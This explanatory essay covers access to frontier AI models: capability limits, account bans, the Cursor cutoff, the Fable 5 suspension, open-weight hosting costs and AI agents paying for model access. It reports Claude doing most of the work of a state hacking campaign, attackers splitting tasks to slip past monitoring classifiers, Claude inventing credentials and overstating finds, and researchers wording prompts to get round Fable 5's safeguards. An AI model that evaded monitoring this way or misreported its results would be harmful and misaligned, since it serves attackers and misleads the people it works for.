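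Anthropic does not sell some abilities even to vetted customers. While training the 5.2 models, it limited how much they improved at skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models and making AI chips run more efficiently. Anthropic says the models perform about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas. According to thezvi's review, METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Passing the vetting does not restore that ability, because Fable and Mythos share the same weights.

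## Customers who were cut off

A buyer with enough money, high enough limits and the seller's approval can still lose access to a model. In September 2025, Anthropic banned a group of suspected spies. In August 2026, OpenAI gave notice to a software company just after a competitor bought it. Between those events, a US government order cut off every Claude Fable 5 customer without warning.

### The espionage campaign

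In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, was using Claude to try to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking.

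Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work in the campaign. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified to Congress about the campaign in December 2025. He estimated that one person using Claude had done the work of a ten-person team (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

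These estimates leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people first had to build the software that directed Claude. He called this the hardest part of the system.

Claude also slowed the operators down by making things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported.

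Anthropic caught the group by monitoring how customers use its models. It runs classifiers that look for cyberattacks and rules that match known malicious patterns, and one of these systems prompted a human investigation. The operators had claimed to be security testers and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually exposed them. This kind of monitoring probably works better against a long campaign than against someone who uses the model for only an afternoon.

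Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. It banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, so some may have worked for up to 24 days after the attacks began. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee considers two weeks fast for a case this hard to detect, but notes that an automated attacker can do a lot in that time. By 2026, Anthropic was closing accounts used for distillation much sooner, often within hours.

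The bans stopped the group from using those accounts, but the operators kept the information they had taken and the software they had built, which relied mostly on freely available security tools. Anthropic also found signs that they had handed their access to some victims' systems to other teams. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so it can't tell whether the group switched to another model. Graham told the hearing that sophisticated attackers were already preparing for the next model.

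### Doubts about the report

Many security researchers were sceptical. Some called the report "made up" or accused Anthropic of exaggerating, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the techniques were standard and detectable with existing tools. He also complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately with companies and research labs.

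Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had sped up compared with ordinary hacking tools, or how often people had to step in.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model when they had their own private models and the seller was likely to notice them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. Klein linked the group to China through its choice of targets and its similarities to earlier Chinese operations. The group also worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, although an impostor could imitate this schedule.

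Only Anthropic has the full records of what Claude did. Graham testified under oath, but he was repeating his employer's findings, so his testimony doesn't independently confirm them. The 80% to 90% figure is therefore uncertain, as is the group's identity. These doubts matter less to the question of access, because Anthropic decided from its own evidence that these customers were attackers and didn't need a court or anyone else to agree before it closed their accounts.

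### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its maker, Anysphere, rents models from several developers, including OpenAI, and lets users choose between them. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares (Shah and Kalia, Reuters), and it completed the purchase on 14 August. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, so a competitor of OpenAI now owned one of its customers. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX and Cursor were already training a model together.

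On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's contract. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change in Cursor's ownership. OpenAI said the 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

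OpenAI, which did not accuse Cursor of doing anything wrong, said it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because other Musk companies had not. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, responded that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" (*OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, International Business Times). OpenAI was never entirely neutral, since it sells Codex, a programming agent that competes with Cursor. OpenAI may have been sincerely worried about SpaceX, but ending Cursor's access also made a competitor's product less useful.

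The 76 days applied only to models Cursor already offered. OpenAI said it would not supply future models, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Cursor's normal service therefore lacked OpenAI's strongest model from the day it came out, two months before the proposed shutoff.

Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, and that he was talking to OpenAI to resolve the dispute. The rest already ran on other models, such as Claude and Cursor's own. If OpenAI kept to its date, Cursor had 76 days to move that 5%. A company that sent half its requests to OpenAI would have had the same time to move ten times as large a share.

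Cursor's users could also keep renting OpenAI's models, though less conveniently, because OpenAI had withdrawn its permission from Cursor and not from them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* explains that they could enter their own OpenAI API key in Cursor's settings and pay OpenAI directly. This works for chat and agent tasks in the editor, but not for autocomplete, background agents or automations. They could also install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor.

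Cursor's negotiated contract gave it almost 11 weeks to prepare, whereas GTG-1002's operators got no notice. But the contract also let OpenAI end a relationship of nearly four years because of something Cursor's owners did. Such a clause is especially awkward for a start-up, whose founders may hope to sell the company. If a supplier has the right to cancel after a sale, that can make the start-up worth less to any buyer the supplier distrusts. The notice period is also less useful if it doesn't cover new models, because a customer can fall behind its competitors while the contract is still running.

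### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, it received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls.

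The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company apologised to customers and said that its other models would stay available.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had worded requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special ability. Other models Anthropic tested, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

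Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. The order cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It warned that every model has some narrow weakness in its safeguards, so no developer could release a new model if one such weakness were enough to force its withdrawal.

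If Anthropic's tests are accurate, this flaw gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The government may still have worried about what else someone could get out of Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5. Anthropic expects people to eventually find universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once, although no tester had found one for Fable 5.

Anthropic and the government settled the matter by negotiation. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

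Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on its own platforms on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, although Anthropic promised to restore their access as quickly as possible.

When the model came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so a customer who had tested Fable 5 in the first three days could not assume that the same requests would still work.

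Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for its tests. Fortune (2026) interpreted this as an attempt to deal with security concerns in advance and avoid further delays. These commitments may make sudden withdrawals less likely, but they also give officials a chance to object before a model goes on sale.

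The suspension could have done much more damage if it had come later. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have depended on it yet. But the 18-day suspension was long compared with the kind of work people buy such a model to do. The Bun port, for example, took 11 days. A team that started a similar project on 9 June would have lost the model on the fourth day and waited longer than the whole project should have taken.

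A more precise order could still shut out some of a customer's staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. Under such controls, a company with engineers from several countries would have had to block some of them from using the model.

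### Planning for a withdrawal

The table compares the three cases.

| Customer | Notice | Substitutes | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | None | Other developers' models or the group's own | Unknown |
| Cursor | 76 days for existing models, none for new ones | Claude, Cursor's own models, or users' own OpenAI accounts | Probably little, because OpenAI handled 5% of traffic |
| Fable 5 users | None | Older Claude models, GPT-5.5 | 18 to 19 days on Anthropic's platforms, longer through cloud companies |

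A substitute model can prevent most of the loss even if it is worse than the original. The hypothetical buyer from the start has $10,000 to spend over 30 days, pays $4 an attempt, can make 100 attempts a day and succeeds half the time, so can normally expect 1,250 finished tasks. If the model is unavailable for 18 of the 30 days, the buyer has time for only 1,200 attempts, which produce 600 finished tasks and leave $5,200 unspent.

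Suppose the buyer uses another model during those 18 days, with the same price and limits but a 40% success rate. The remaining $5,200 pays for 1,300 attempts and produces 520 more finished tasks, for a total of 1,120. The buyer then loses about 10% of the work to the suspension instead of 52%. Switching would help much less with a task that only the withdrawn model could do.

The buyer has to prepare a substitute in advance by testing it on their own work and regularly using a second account. Someone who opens their first Anthropic account on the day another seller cuts them off might start with a spend cap of $500 a month.

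The second account must also give access to a different developer's models. Buying Fable 5 from Amazon as well as from Anthropic would not have helped in June.

Suppose that each developer has a chance r of cutting the buyer off during a project for reasons of its own, and that there is a chance g of a government order that stops all of them from serving the buyer. If the developers' decisions are independent, the chance that a buyer with n developers loses all of them is

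g + (1 − g) × r<sup>n</sup>

With illustrative values of 5% for r and 1% for g, the chance is 5.95% with one developer, 1.25% with two and 1.01% with three. Most of the reduction comes from adding the second developer. Adding more can't bring the chance below 1%, because an order that binds all developers has that chance of occurring.

The developers' decisions aren't fully independent either. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic shared technical traces of the group with other developers so they could look for it on their own platforms. A buyer banned for misuse is therefore more likely to lose its accounts with other developers. An honest buyer mistaken for an attacker faces the same risk if other developers trust that judgement. A dispute like the one between OpenAI and Musk is less likely to spread, because other developers may want the customer.

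The June order named only Anthropic, but Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A buyer who lost Fable 5 and turned to OpenAI's newest model could have run into a second restriction. Older models from both companies remained on sale, so a buyer who did not need the latest model could continue working.

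Buyers who depend on the newest models are the most exposed, because officials know least about what those models can do and have the most reason to intervene. A buyer outside the United States faces an additional risk, because an order can cut off only foreigners. Buying from more American developers wouldn't protect it from an order that covers all of them, so it would need something those developers can't switch off, such as an open-weight model on its own chips.

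## Renting an open-weight model instead

On 5 November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot had been selling the model through its own API for less than two weeks. Now any company with enough chips can run the model and sell its output. A buyer that Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to serve can rent the model from one of these companies, or rent chips and run the model itself.

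### What the open-weight models cost

The table compares three open-weight models with three from Anthropic. The scores come from the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published a new version of the index on 27 October. The last price column gives the cost of the example agent job (1 million tokens written to the cache, 9 million read from it and 500,000 of output).

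| Model | Score | Input | Cache read | Output | Example job | Who may run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $31.80 | Anthropic and its cloud partners |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $16.80 | Anthropic and its cloud partners |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $8.80 | Anyone, but large hosts need an agreement |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.47 | Anthropic and its cloud partners |
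| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.48 | Anyone |
| Amazon Ergo | None yet | $1.00 | $0.03 | $3.00 | $2.77 | Anyone who follows Amazon's usage policy |

The Fable 5.2 score comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Kimi's input and output prices. Its cache-read price is calculated from those prices and the average in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, which is $1.54 per million tokens for a mix of seven parts cached text, two parts input and one part output. The job costs for the open-weight models assume that cache writes cost the same as ordinary input.

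The DeepSeek prices are for off-peak hours and double at peak times (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, 2026). DeepSeek updated the model on 17 October without changing its prices, and again published it under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use (Exame, *DeepSeek atualiza IA com promessa de respostas mais rápidas e menor custo*, 2026). Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December. The Ergo price is for Amazon's own service (Business Today, *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model that companies can run*).

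Buyers accepted by the closed developers have little reason to choose open-weight models on price. Haiku 5.5 scores higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and costs about the same. The example job costs $8.40 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol, slightly less than on Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, Kimi scored 46 at a cost of $3.68 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27.

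For a buyer who has been refused, the useful comparison is with Fable 5.2. If checking the work is free, Kimi costs less per finished job than Fable as long as it succeeds at least 28% as often, and DeepSeek costs less as long as it succeeds at least 1.5% as often. If each check costs $10, the thresholds rise to 45% for Kimi and 25% for DeepSeek.

Checking the answers from DeepSeek's model is important. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* reports that the model answered 43% of the questions on a knowledge test correctly, a good score for an open-weight model, but often made up an answer when it lacked the correct one.

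The open-weight models are already competitive on some work. Google tests models on 30 long tasks in Android app development, and on 10 November it published results for Kimi and DeepSeek, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. Kimi passed 24% of the tasks, more than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and DeepSeek passed 17.3%. A run of the test cost $317.40 with Kimi and $9.90 with DeepSeek, so Kimi cost about 23 times as much per task passed.

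### How hosting works

A host downloads the weights, loads them onto its chips and starts a program that answers requests. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page shows how to do this with vLLM, a free program that accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. A customer whose software already works with OpenAI's API can switch by changing the server address, the key and the model's name, though the new model may need different prompts to work well.

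Many hosts can sell the same model. On 5 October, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 hosts for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, while Artificial Analysis counts 11. The table shows the three hosts with the lowest input prices on ModelIndex.ai's list, what the example job costs on each, and how long each takes to write the output.

| Host | Input | Cache read | Output | Tokens per second | Uptime | Example job | Writing time |
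|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relace | $0.652 | $0.45 | $13.00 | 150 | 90.1% | $11.20 | 56 minutes |
| InferenceNet | $0.67 | $0.22 | $14.00 | 7 | 99.8% | $9.65 | 20 hours |
| Wafer | $0.70 | $0.45 | $15.00 | 69 | 99.5% | $12.25 | 2 hours |

The job costs least on InferenceNet because of its low cache-read price, but InferenceNet is so slow that the job takes most of a day. Relace is the fastest, but it was unavailable almost a tenth of the time. If an outage stops an agent partway through a job, the agent may have to repeat work, which could cost more than the difference in price between providers.

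Hosts also differ in precision, the number of bits they use to store each of the model's weights. Moving from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed by three quarters and usually speeds up the model, but rounding the weights can make its answers worse. Relace and InferenceNet both use 4 bits. Artificial Analysis therefore compares each host's accuracy with that of a reference service for the same model. It also records failed requests, which made up 5.4% of those it sent to Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro service.

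Moonshot's licence gives it some power over hosts. A company that sells access to K3.1 Pro and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Neither of these conditions, as Metro Libre describes them, requires a host to check who its customers are. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such conditions.

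Each host decides whom to serve, so one refusal restricts a buyer much less than it would with a closed model. If each host had an 80% chance of turning away a particular buyer, and they decided independently, the chance that all 11 would do so is about 9%. With 26 hosts, it is 0.3%. The decisions would not be independent if a law applied to every host in a country, but the buyer could still look for a host abroad.

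### Hiring chips

The buyer can avoid hosts by renting a server, which first needs enough memory to hold all of the model's parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, although it uses about 104 billion of them for each token. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the weights at 5.6 terabytes with 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes with 4 bits. Eight data-centre chips with 288 gigabytes each could hold the smaller version and leave about 900 gigabytes for customers' text.

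DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is much smaller. It has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes (DeepSeek, 2026). At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 276 gigabytes. The model stores only 890 bytes for each token of cached text, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs 89 megabytes. This small cache helps explain how DeepSeek can charge only 2% of its input price for cache reads.

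Hiring becomes cheaper than paying a host when the server is busy for more than a certain share of the time:

u = H / (J × c)

where

- u is the share of the time that the server must be busy;
- H is the cost of hiring it for an hour;
- J is the number of jobs it can finish in an hour at full load;
- c is the price a host charges per job.

Suppose an eight-chip server costs $30 an hour and can generate 1,000 tokens a second with Kimi across all the jobs it runs at once. At full load, it finishes 7.2 example jobs an hour, at $4.17 each. Moonshot charges $8.80 per job, so hiring the server is cheaper if it is busy at least 47% of the time, or about 82 jobs a day. These speeds are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. At 500 tokens a second, the server would have to be busy 95% of the time, and at 2,000 tokens a second, only 24%.

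DeepSeek's prices are harder to beat. Its model uses 6.5 times fewer parameters per generated token than Kimi. If the same server could generate tokens 6.5 times as fast, it would finish about 47 jobs an hour at 64 cents each. That is more than DeepSeek's off-peak price of 48 cents, so the buyer would lose money even if the server were always busy. To match the peak price, the server would have to be busy 67% of the time.

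A buyer with a single agent would pay far more per job, because the low cost per job comes from serving many customers at once. If one job runs alone on the server at 50 tokens a second, writing its output takes 2.8 hours and renting the server costs $83, more than nine times what Moonshot charges.

Large operators have a further advantage because they can spread a model over many machines and keep cached text on separate storage. DeepSeek invites companies with about 2,000 chips and a storage cluster to get in touch if they want to run V4.1 Flash on a large scale. At the same hourly rate per chip, 2,000 chips would cost $7,500 an hour, or $5.4 million for 30 days.

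Privacy and continuity can justify the extra cost of a private server. Business Today reports that Amazon promotes Ergo as a way to keep a company's prompts and code away from outside AI providers, which could learn from them. A private copy also can't change without the buyer's consent. On 14 September, DeepSeek began sending all requests for V4 Pro, its previous flagship, to V4.1 Flash instead. It said the newer model was better and cheaper, but customers who had tested their software on V4 Pro had to test it again. DeepSeek had published the V4 weights, so customers with a copy could keep using the old model.

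### How far behind the open-weight models are

A common way to measure the lag is to ask how long after a closed model reaches a given level an open-weight model does the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one index. Mozilla, which supports open models, calculated its own figure from METR's time horizons. Its formula amounts to

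L = D × log<sub>2</sub>(R)

where L is the lag, D is the time the closed models take to double the length of task they can complete, and R is how many times longer the closed models' tasks are at a given date. With D at 5.5 months and R at 1.74, the lag is 4.4 months.

Mozilla also found that open-weight models doubled their task length faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That is a long time to assume the trends will hold, and tests published since September suggest the gap is larger than Mozilla thought.

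The UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months, but warns against applying this to other abilities.

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the test. Under the previous version of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the best closed one. When Artificial Analysis changed the tests in October, the gap became 12 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 45 on the old version and 32 on the new one, while Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both. Fable 5.2 came out two weeks later and widened the gap to 19 points.

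One explanation is that 60% of the new index uses questions or answers that developers cannot see. A developer can train a model towards a public test, intentionally or not, which raises the model's score without making it equally good at other work. However, the new index also gives more weight to scientific research, where open-weight models are weak. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%.

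Amazon (2026) provides better evidence for the first explanation, because it tested models on programming tasks of both kinds. The table shows the results.

| Model | DeepSWE, a public test | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Amazon Ergo | 74.2% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.1% | 40.8% |

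Both open-weight models beat the leading closed models on the public test but trailed them by at least 15 points on the private one. Amazon has an interest in how Ergo ranks among the open-weight models, but not in making it look worse than competitors' closed models. The private tasks come from Amazon's businesses, so another company might see a different gap.

These results also show that the lag was at least three months. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and three months later none of the open-weight models Amazon tested had matched it on the private tasks. But two of them, Ergo and Kimi, had passed GPT-5.5, which was on sale by June. A buyer using Ergo or Kimi in December could therefore do more of this work than OpenAI's paying customers could at the start of the summer.

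### Whether controls only delay access

If open-weight models catch up within months, refusing to sell someone a closed model may only delay them. The best example is in cybersecurity, where the restricted Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench in June. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% in Moonshot's own tests, according to IT之家. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.

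The two companies may have run the test differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Kimi scored much lower than GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym, a related test (20.7% versus 42.4%). Kimi had also not caught up with the restricted models on sale by then.

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi's cyber abilities by removing cybersecurity data from its training. On Moonshot's own set of difficult security problems, the published model solved 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without this restriction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 85.7%, so the restriction does little to stop an attacker who can download DeepSeek's model instead. Kimi's licence also lets people train it further, and someone with suitable data could try to restore what Moonshot left out.

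Once people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June. If officials ordered Moonshot to withdraw K3.1 Pro, the company could remove the files from Hugging Face, but every host with a copy could keep running it.

The same capability can also get cheaper over time. Moonshot charges a third less for K3.1 Pro than it did for K3, which came out in July. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026) reports that the average price of a paid token on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers and hosts, fell by 83% between early January and mid-November 2026. This average includes closed models, and it falls when customers move to cheaper models even if no seller cuts its prices. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of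 OpenRouter's catalogue that didn't adjust for quality, found no measurable change since 2023 in the typical price gap between open and closed models.

But a delay can be valuable. If the length of the tasks the best models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months leaves an excluded buyer with models that can handle tasks 57% as long. If it doubles every three months, that falls to 36%. The lag also gives defenders a head start of about four months, though this helps only those who use it to repair their software.

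Controls may also lengthen the delay. If distillation matters as much to Chinese developers as American officials claim, blocking it would slow the open-weight models too. Anthropic's strongest defences date from October and OpenAI's from November, so the models released by December are too early to show an effect.

The supply of new open-weight models also depends on companies choosing to publish them. Alibaba, which has published many of its Qwen models, offered Qwen4-Max only through an API when it launched in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Governments could also discourage publication, though Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning open weights and decided against it. A ban would leave existing models in circulation but could stop excluded buyers from getting better ones. A US ban would work only if other countries adopted it too,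 since most of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

### Identity checks on people who rent chips

Governments could instead require hosts and chip providers to identify their customers. Hosts can detect misuse more easily than chip providers because they receive the prompts. They can run classifiers on them and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. A chip provider normally sees how heavily a customer uses a server but not the prompts, so it would have to rely mostly on identity and payment records.

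A computing-power threshold meant for people who train large models would not cover a buyer who only runs one. In the example above, renting a server for 30 days costs $21,600, enough time to finish about 5,200 agent jobs. A threshold low enough to cover that rental would also cover large numbers of ordinary businesses, and a buyer could still split the work between two providers or use a provider in a country without the rule.

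Checks would probably work better against large users than small ones. Someone who needs 2,000 chips for a month has to find a provider with that many available and pay it millions of dollars, which makes it harder to use someone else's identity. Someone who needs only eight could buy a server, and no provider would be there to check them.

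## An AI agent as the buyer

The theory that money converts into capability was first about AI systems, but every buyer so far has been a person or a company. An AI agent can already send questions to another model and use the answers. To buy those answers without human help, it would need money, a means of payment, an account in the name of a person or company, and documents for any identity check. The seller, which monitors use, would also have to allow what the agent did.

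An agent may have all of these or almost none, depending on who stands behind it. The table compares four situations.

| Situation | Money and payment | Account and identity check | Who can notice a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent working under its owner's account | The owner's | The owner's | The seller and the owner |
| Agent with its own wallet | Money from the owner or its own earnings, usually in digital currency | Someone else's, unless the seller requires neither | The seller, which may not know who is responsible |
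| Agent using credentials without permission | The victim's | The victim's | The seller and the victim |
| System outside anyone's control | Earned or stolen | None in its own name | The seller and any company that hosts the system |

### Spending the owner's money

An ordinary agent works under the account of the person or company that runs it. The owner has already paid the seller and passed any identity check, so the agent gets the owner's rate limits, spend cap and permissions. It loses access if the seller closes the account.

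The owner can let the agent decide how much to buy. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests this with 304 tasks in which an agent has a budget and can rely on cheap evidence, pay for better evidence, pass the problem to a stronger, more expensive model, or stop. One of the benchmark's measures is the lower of the agent's accuracy on tasks that reward spending more and its accuracy on tasks that reward saving. An agent that always buys the stronger model therefore scores badly on this measure, as does one that never buys it.

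Owners are giving agents more control over money. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents make transfers or trades instead of only reading data.

Anthropic tested how well an agent manages real money by having a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, lost money in the first phase, partly because employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and more shops, in which most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

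Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, which cut discounts by about 80%. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

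Claudius had no way to pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. Anthropic doesn't report what Claudius's tokens cost, so the shop's profits don't show whether it could have covered that cost.

Wall Street Journal reporters tested a version of the shop in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000 and ran out of money after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

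Newer models do better in simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. The agent's score is its year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs. In a related test with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about $31 a day over the year, roughly the price of one run of the example agent job on Claude Fable 5.2.

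### An agent with its own wallet

Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the wallet, and software can hold a key as easily as a person can. An agent can therefore own a wallet without a bank account, and several companies have built ways for agents to spend the money in their wallets.

The most widely used protocol for payments by AI agents is x402, which makes payment part of a web request. The buyer's software requests something from a server, such as a page of financial data, and the server replies with a price. The software repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A service called a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain, and the server sends the data. Almost all the money moves as USDC, a digital currency designed to stay worth one dollar.

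*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) counted 198.9 million x402 payments between May 2025 and September 2026, totaling about $52.7 million, an average of 26 cents each. Anthropic took in the same total about every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Agents made only a small part of these payments. Hodge first removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.62 million. A scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent, so Hodge used two tests to estimate the agents' share:

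- The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size.
- The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either registration as an agent or payments to more than one seller.

The looser test gave 7.5%, or about $1.9 million, and the stricter one gave 0.6%, or about $150,000. Both could be too low, because an agent that keeps buying one service at a fixed price looks like a script. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* adjusts the data differently and puts x402's total volume at only about $15 million.

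In late 2025, agents spent much of their money on speculative digital tokens and a single AI-analysis service. A single payment contract dominated their spending in the first half of 2026, and spending on AI services returned in mid-2026. Visa describes the typical purchase as an API call or a small amount of computing power. Hodge puts the agents' recent spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The top of that range would pay for 346 runs of the example job on Fable 5.2.

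Other payment systems differ in how closely they involve a person. Google's AP2 checks that a user authorised the agent's purchase, and a system from OpenAI and Stripe lets users buy from a shop during a conversation with an assistant. MPP, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, handles payments between machines, including for model output.

A digital currency wallet does not give an agent an account with Anthropic or OpenAI. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that some services selling access to language models accept digital currency. But a service that resells a closed model needs its own account with the developer, and the developer can close that account.

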